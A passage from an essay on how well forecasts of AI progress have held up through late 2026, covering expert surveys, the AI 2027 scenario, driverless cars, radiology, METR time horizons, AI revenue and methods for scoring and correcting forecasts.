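The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected a wait of 30 years, but it lasted less than two, so their date was about 28 years too late. A strict grader might not count the Riemann proof as the AI's own work, because Alpöge guided the early part of it, but the error would still be nearly as large. The panel's question allowed for human help. If the median expert's probability rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, it reached 50% around 2038, about 12 years too late.

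The panel gave a 20% chance of a solution by 2030, so one early solution doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The survey's error is harder to excuse, though a median alone doesn't show how much probability respondents gave to the next few years.

Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The gap turned out to be small, though the distinction was sensible, since nobody can train a model on an unknown answer.

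In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". In 2020, Christian Szegedy had observed that computers passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematics, reports that colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and describes it as apparently conservative now. Szegedy's prediction was much closer than those of the surveyed researchers, but two data points could have supported almost any date.

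The survey's dates for HLMI are not necessarily decades too late just because its date for the mathematics result was. The 2023 respondents misjudged which abilities would come first, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of HLMI than its size suggests. They expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem. If that order had been right, HLMI would exist by now. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, they named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. Proofs are also unusually easy for computers to check, unlike the installation of wiring in a house, which the respondents expected AI to manage in 17 years.

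### *AI 2027*

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, depicts AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent, both in 2027.

The group considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The two often differ, because an event can be delayed by decades but can't come before today. If someone gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Anyone who treats the scenario as a median forecast will judge it too harshly.

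In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the pace of real progress with the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. Overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, while most of the descriptive ones were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
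| Annual revenue rate of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The least accurate prediction in the table is for SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. The best score was 72% when the scenario was written, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

The grade of 65% depends on several choices. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so the group averaged by category instead. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace that the group's 2025 model implied, but at only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error.

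*AI 2027* places the start of its rapid takeoff about 21 months after publication and the end about 33 months after. If progress runs at 65% of that pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and in research staff to slow.

By October 2026 events looked closer to the scenario. Todd reports that they were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace overall, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Revenue had overtaken its predictions by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company. In November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed-up was five months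 ahead of the scenario.

A reader who assumed in April 2025 that progress would be slower than *AI 2027* predicted would have been right. At least for mathematics, though, the surveys were wrong by much more in the other direction, predicting progress that was too slow. The gap between *AI 2027*'s predictions and actual progress has also been shrinking.

### Dates from company leaders

*AI 2027* noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to statements by Sam Altman in Bloomberg and Demis Hassabis in the newsletter Big Technology. For Anthropic's Dario Amodei, they link to the *Wall Street Journal*'s live coverage of January 21, 2025, whose headline gave his view that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

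All three dates are still open, and Amodei's prediction will be hard to grade even after its date passes, because "could" doesn't specify a probability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records a more precise forecast from May 2026, when Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, some AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. The Brier score for that forecast will be 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

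Todd estimates that over the 18 months to October 2026, someone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever leaders expected in six months would have done pretty well. This is one observer's rule of thumb, fitted after the event, but it suggests delays of months rather than the decades of delay that followed Herbert Simon's predictions.

### Timelines in late 2026

By late 2026 several well-known forecasters expected some form of human-level AI within a few years, but they were forecasting different things.

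| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
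| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

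In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. They had added new methods because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. One estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and projects how that speedup will grow.

Less than three months later, METR's report led all of the project's forecasters to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI would probably reach this level by the end of 2027 even if progress only continued at its recent rate. Projecting the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, while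 projecting the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028.

Most of these methods depend on data or reports from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecast also changed greatly in one quarter and could change back, and the group said its analysis of why its earlier model had failed was highly preliminary.

On November 25, Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half and gave 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower standard than HLMI, so Legg's date can't be compared directly with the surveys' dates.

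The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had changed position less than two weeks earlier. At the start of 2026 or soon after, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress showed that models can find new ideas, which many people had doubted. But progress in AI research may not be as fast, because testing an idea there often takes an expensive experiment, while a computer can check a proof.

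In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is later than the AI Futures Project's dates, but 76 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for automating all occupations. Erdil also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion before 2029, giving it a 20% chance.

The panel's experts and superforecasters answered before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's report on Anthropic, but their expectations had already been rising. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and in spring 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

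HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can say how wrong these dates for it are. The 2023 survey gave it a 10% chance by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will fit the forecast but barely help show whether the forecast was good. The AI Futures Project took a greater risk of being proved wrong, because a year without a superhuman AI researcher would count clearly against its forecast, unless governments or companies had slowed development. But its definition of such a researcher depends on which team a company would rather have. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

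## Where AI has still arrived later than promised

The expectation that AI will progress more slowly than predicted has been much more accurate for promises to put AI to practical use than for forecasts of test scores. The best modern evidence for it comes from driverless cars.

### Driverless cars

In December 2015, Elon Musk told *Fortune* that Tesla's cars would be completely autonomous in about two years. In August 2016, Ford promised driverless taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. The next month, Lyft cofounder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

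Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner a year later. Tesla did not offer rides with an empty driver's seat until June 2025, and even then an employee sat on the passenger side. Musk's predicted date was at least seven and a half years too early, whereas recent predictions by AI company leaders have been off by months.

Waymo, which began as a project at Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Forecasts that such a service would merely exist by 2021 were right, but the forecasts about scale failed. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By comparison, Uber handled about 270 million rides and deliveries a week in the third quarter of 2025.

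Waymo's driverless cars seem to drive well. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. A company's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the difference is large.

Driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

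### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals ignored Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine that American training programs were offering a record 1,208 radiology positions, that vacancies were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015. The *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29% shortage for 2024. A medical graduate who started radiology training in 2016 would have finished around 2022 and had no trouble finding work.

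Radiologists use AI, and by 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 programs for radiology, but most look for one or a few conditions on one kind of scan. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, and took up 36% of their time in a study that Mousa cites.

Rising demand for scans can also use up the time AI saves. Digital images made radiologists much faster in the early 2000s, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. If AI cut the work on each scan by a third and doctors ordered 50% more scans, radiologists would be as busy as before.

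Hinton told the *Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he turns out to be right about image analysis, his career advice was bad, because it assumed that a program that read scans better would soon replace the people who read them.

### Why good systems spread slowly

#### Rare failures

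Some failures are so serious that a system has to be tested for them at great length. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, driverless cars would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, with about a 5% chance of causing none. A company's cars would therefore need to travel 275 million miles without a death, roughly the distance Waymo's whole fleet had covered without drivers by mid-2026.

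A benchmark of 500 questions can't reveal a mistake that happens once in a million cases. A manager also can't assume that a system that handles hard cases will handle easy ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts at many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Robustness has improved more slowly than Hypermind's forecasters predicted in 2021, which prolongs this problem.

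#### Liability and regulation

In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a little over a year later. Taking away a bad driver's license stops one person from driving, but a company's driverless cars all run much the same software, so a regulator who finds a dangerous fault in one has good reason to stop them all.

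#### Reorganizing work and reviewing it

A business often has to change how it works before it benefits from a new technology. Even then, the need to check results can limit the benefit. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14. Proofs written for a computer to check spare people most of this work, but few jobs have anything comparable.

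OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its own researchers use AI, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of the text the company's agents produced.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a general theory from these delays. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

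"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their first uses, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model can appear in months, but a hospital or a bank has to find out where it fails, retrain staff, and change its procedures and contracts. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings around the flow of production instead of a central steam engine.

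The health software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that rapid progress in AI research would remove these limits, since organizations can learn much of what they need to know only by using a system in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. They expect people to stay in control and more jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

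The theory explains driverless cars and radiology well, but its comparison with electricity is weak. A company can start using a language model through computers it already owns, and an AI agent might eventually do some of the reorganizing and checking itself. The main disagreement between this theory and forecasts of rapid change is over how much of that work agents could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AI has probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which makes that prediction less secure, though a tie doesn't refute it. Their case for slow deployment could hold even if AI surpassed human forecasters.

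### Measurements of real work

Programming provides the clearest measurement of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple model shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose a team spends 36% of its time writing code and the rest on design, testing, review and meetings. If AI lets it write code 2.8 times as fast, a release that used to take 100 days takes 64 days plus 36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 days. The team then finishes 30% more releases in a year. Even if writing code took no time, the team would finish only 56% more.

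Another 2026 study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that speed need not ruin quality. But the study counted code changes, and the benefit to the firm's customers may have grown much less.

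In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They were also poor reviewers of their own output, preferring it to better work by people.

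This was one small organization with high standards, and work that doesn't meet them can still save time. But Epoch AI had already warned that benchmarks of AI research are unusually clean, with quick feedback and few tasks running at once, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code.

National statistics show little effect from AI so far. US output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Todd notes that he and most other forecasters had predicted no large effects on output or employment by now.

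### Naam's argument about task lengths

If AI is useful at work but unreliable, it matters how long a task someone can safely give it. The writer and futurist Ramez Naam argues that METR's time horizons, which seem to measure this length, badly overstate it. In September he had published a skeptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google.

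Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80% success. He then divides these time horizons by the length of task AI completes at the same success rate inside each company. The figures for Google come from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Benchmark-based estimate or forecast | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
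|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and 177 gives Naam's estimates of the internal figures, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The comparison that uses the same models is the fairest, because the other two also include differences between models or errors in an older forecast.

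#### Checking the OpenAI figure

OpenAI published new figures on November 18. They show how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in, as The Rundown AI reports. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Applying the same assumption to OpenAI's figures gives a rough time horizon for real work:

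| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This supports Naam's figure of about 12 minutes and his claim that progress at 80% success has been much slower than the benchmarks suggest. But OpenAI's agents, though still unreliable on short tasks, became much better at long ones. Their implied horizon at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

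The calculation rests on only two success rates, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers changed which tasks they gave agents, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better tasks. Even so, the agents' performance is uneven. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

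#### METR's latest update

METR updated its own estimates on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week refers to 50% success, METR's usual measure, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data.

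METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff graded new tests of AI that models had designed and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's use of such tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results fit Naam's view that tasks with checkable answers make AI look more capable than it is.

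#### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap comes from whose time each organization measures. METR compares AI with skilled people who are often new to the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that counts as two hours at OpenAI might count as ten or more by METR's standard. That would greatly shrink the gap, but it wouldn't explain why the 80% figure has hardly grown.

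Naam's essay ends with three further objections: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks would lower the 80% figure most. If a fifth of the tasks researchers assigned in October were impossible, for example because a file was missing, OpenAI's success rates would imply a time horizon of 44 minutes on the rest, instead of 16. That is a large correction, but far too small to close a 33-fold gap.

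The benchmark figures in this comparison are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

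Ratios of task lengths can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks. A model whose time horizon grows from 12 minutes to 30 has therefore improved very little, despite the 2.5-fold increase. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, the multiples in Naam's table exaggerate the difference in ability.

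Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. The increase suggests rapid progress, but Anthropic's figures don't include a time horizon to compare with OpenAI's.

In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) cites OpenAI's data as evidence against METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, yet the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has almost leveled off while its use of agents has risen sharply. But experiments need compute as well as labor, and researchers could also make faster progress by choosing better experiments.

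Naam is right that a benchmark time horizon is not the length of a task that an employee can hand over without checking the result. But whether an agent is useful depends on how long the task and the check take, not only on whether it succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 30 minutes. Delegating it saves 53 minutes on average, even if failed attempts are worthless. Delegating a 12-minute task with an 80% success rate and a ten-minute check saves nothing. This may be why OpenAI's researchers delegate so much despite complaining of "AI slop". In October, their agents worked a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day.

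### Revenue, use and public concern

Paying customers have adopted AI faster than even enthusiasts expected. At the end of 2024, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualized revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI a year later. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains less than half of the error. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

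Forecasters guessed too low again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the same date may prove too high.

AI use at work also grew more than expected. Most forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But people still did more than 94% of tasks without AI. If AI saved a quarter of the time on the tasks it was used for, the total saving would be 1.4% of working time, spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out. AI can therefore spread faster than forecast and still barely affect national productivity.

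Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more than they gain if many are still experimenting. The AI Digest respondents, however, overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. Some had thought job losses or fears about AI safety would cause a surge.

### Could funding shrink while capability grows?

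Senator compares the present boom with the expert systems boom of the 1980s and describes three ways such a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, where systems fall short of inflated hopes and funding dries up, as it did after the 1980s collapse. The second is realism, where people learn what the technology is good for and the bubble deflates slowly. The third is explosion, where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but does not rule out explosion.

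Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. That is more than 80 times as much after inflation, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending. In the 1980s, small companies built specialized computers mainly for research laboratories, while some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips. 78% of organizations now use AI for at least one purpose.

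These differences make a sudden collapse of the industry less likely, but larger investments also require larger returns to justify them. Senator cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. That study used a small sample and counted a pilot as a success only if it had a measurable effect on profit. Profit matters to investors, but the figure is weak evidence of whether employees found the tools useful.

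Funding could therefore shrink even if the technology doesn't fail. Suppose investors pay for data centers expecting AI revenue to triple from $100 billion to $300 billion, and it only doubles. The industry would have had an excellent year, but it would have too many data centers and would probably order fewer new ones. Something similar happened with the internet, when the Nasdaq stock index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 while the number of people online kept growing.

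A price war could have the same effect, since low prices help customers but hurt the companies that sell the models. In the 1980s customers would not pay for expert system software that came without knowledge of their business, and the companies that specialized in it disappeared. Their methods survived as ordinary features of products such as Oracle's databases. Senator also warns that a disaster caused by careless deployment could bring heavy regulation and end funding for both applications and research.

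Investors showed little sign of retreating in November 2026, just after Anthropic's stock market debut, which MIT Technology Review called a blockbuster. If spending on training stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would still multiply the compute available by about 1.5 each year, compared with five at present. Better software would add to that, though probably more slowly than now. AI would keep improving, but more slowly, much as neural networks did during the slump of the 1990s.

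## How to correct a forecast of AI progress

A forecaster whose predicted dates for AI milestones have been too late can move the next date earlier, widen its range or change the forecasting method. Moving the date is easiest, but it helps only if the old errors were mostly in one direction and their cause persists.

### Measuring bias

To test for bias, graders check whether results land evenly across the percentiles of a forecaster's predictions, as they should over many forecasts. Suppose ten results landed at the 35th, 52nd, 61st, 70th, 78th, 83rd, 88th, 91st, 95th and 98th percentiles. Only one lies below the 52nd percentile, when about five should.

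That gap of 42 points is the widest in the list, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the widest gap. With ten independent results, luck alone would produce a gap above 41 points less than 5% of the time, so the forecaster probably expects too little progress.

Prieto ran this test on the Metaculus tournament, after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. The tournament as a whole showed no bias. Neither did an earlier Metaculus series, but only 34 questions in the earlier series had answers, too few to split by subject.

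Results can also pile up at both ends of the forecast ranges. This means that the ranges were too narrow, and moving them all earlier or later would not fix the problem. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) reviews readers' 90% ranges for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, no possible answer falls within more than half of the ranges. Enthusiasts and skeptics were both overconfident. If 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 2.4 times as wide.

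For yes-or-no questions, a grader can subtract the outcome (1 or 0) from each probability and average the differences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applied this to three language models that forecast 568 events of many kinds. The averages ran from +0.07 to +0.14, so the models overestimated the probability of events on average. The grader has to choose the questions before knowing the answers. Otherwise, a grader who collects only events that happened, as people do when they list AI's surprises, will get a negative average for every forecaster who was less than certain.

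#### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%:

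| | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| Experts (8.6%) | 2.45 | 0.09 |

The event happened, so the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance, received a log-score penalty 1.32 larger than that of the experts, who had given it 8.6%. When such an event doesn't happen, the lower forecast's penalty is only 0.07 smaller, so the superforecasters would need about 20 of those questions to make up for this one. Forecasting 2.3% instead of 8.6% gives a better average score only if such events happen less than about 5% of the time.

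### Percentage scores do not rise in a straight line

Benchmark forecasts have often been too low because people expected a score to gain the same number of points each year. Todd made this mistake in early 2025 because he hadn't fully appreciated that, under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

Doubling works as a rough guide at low scores, but it would soon carry a score past 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

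log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 2% has odds of 0.0204, and 4% has odds of 0.0417, which is 2.04 times as high. A score of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 2.04 gives 0.227, which is a score of 18.5%. If the odds keep growing by the same factor, the score follows an S-shaped curve:

| Period | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
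| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |
| 7 | 16% | 75% |

The two forecasts are two points apart after the second period and 59 points apart after the seventh.

Results on FrontierMath, the test of very hard mathematics, show both the value and the weakness of extrapolating in log-odds. The best score rose from 2% in mid-December 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Another year of the same growth in log-odds would give 96%, while a straight line would give 79%. The actual score was 94% by September 2026. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% within days of the 2% result. A forecast starting from 24% would have been 60% in log-odds and 57% with a straight line, both far too low. A forecaster should therefore fit the curve to many results, since one model can shift either end of a two-point trend.

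Log-odds also assume that a perfect score is possible. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, because they expected scores to rise quickly through the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found their reasoning sound and was slightly puzzled that it failed. It cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, which is too few to explain a best score of 81%. If a tenth of a test is unsolvable, a forecaster can divide every score by 0.9 before converting it to log-odds.

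But forecasters can also overcorrect for a test's ceiling. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calculated in January 2026 that the forecast for Epoch AI's index implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. Cotra lowered this to perhaps 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a test. The score had passed both figures by September.

### Will a fast trend last?

Todd's other mistake was to hedge between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

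If luck produced an unusually good year, a more ordinary one will probably follow. But a change with a lasting cause, such as training models to reason, can continue for as long as the cause does. In early 2026 the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gave a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning had grown quickly from a small share of training compute, and it could not keep growing that fast once the share was large.

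Even if AI progress slowed to its old rate, the gains from the faster period would remain. According to the post, time horizons that double every three and a half months for two years end up about ten times as long as they would if they doubled every seven months. Someone who expects growth to slow should therefore project from today's level, not from the level the old trend would have reached by now.

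The trend is often unclear. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The last column applies each doubling time to a system with a five-hour time horizon.

| Trend used | Doubling time | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 87 hours |

The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give 51 hours instead of 87.

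Part of the recent speed may be an artifact of METR's tasks, because Fithian found little difference in difficulty between the two-minute and 30-minute ones. METR estimates that the time horizon at 50% success rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o in 2024 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and about 40% of the doublings took place below 30 minutes. But progress on Epoch AI's index also sped up in 2024, so the artifact can't be the whole explanation.

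#### Mixing two trends

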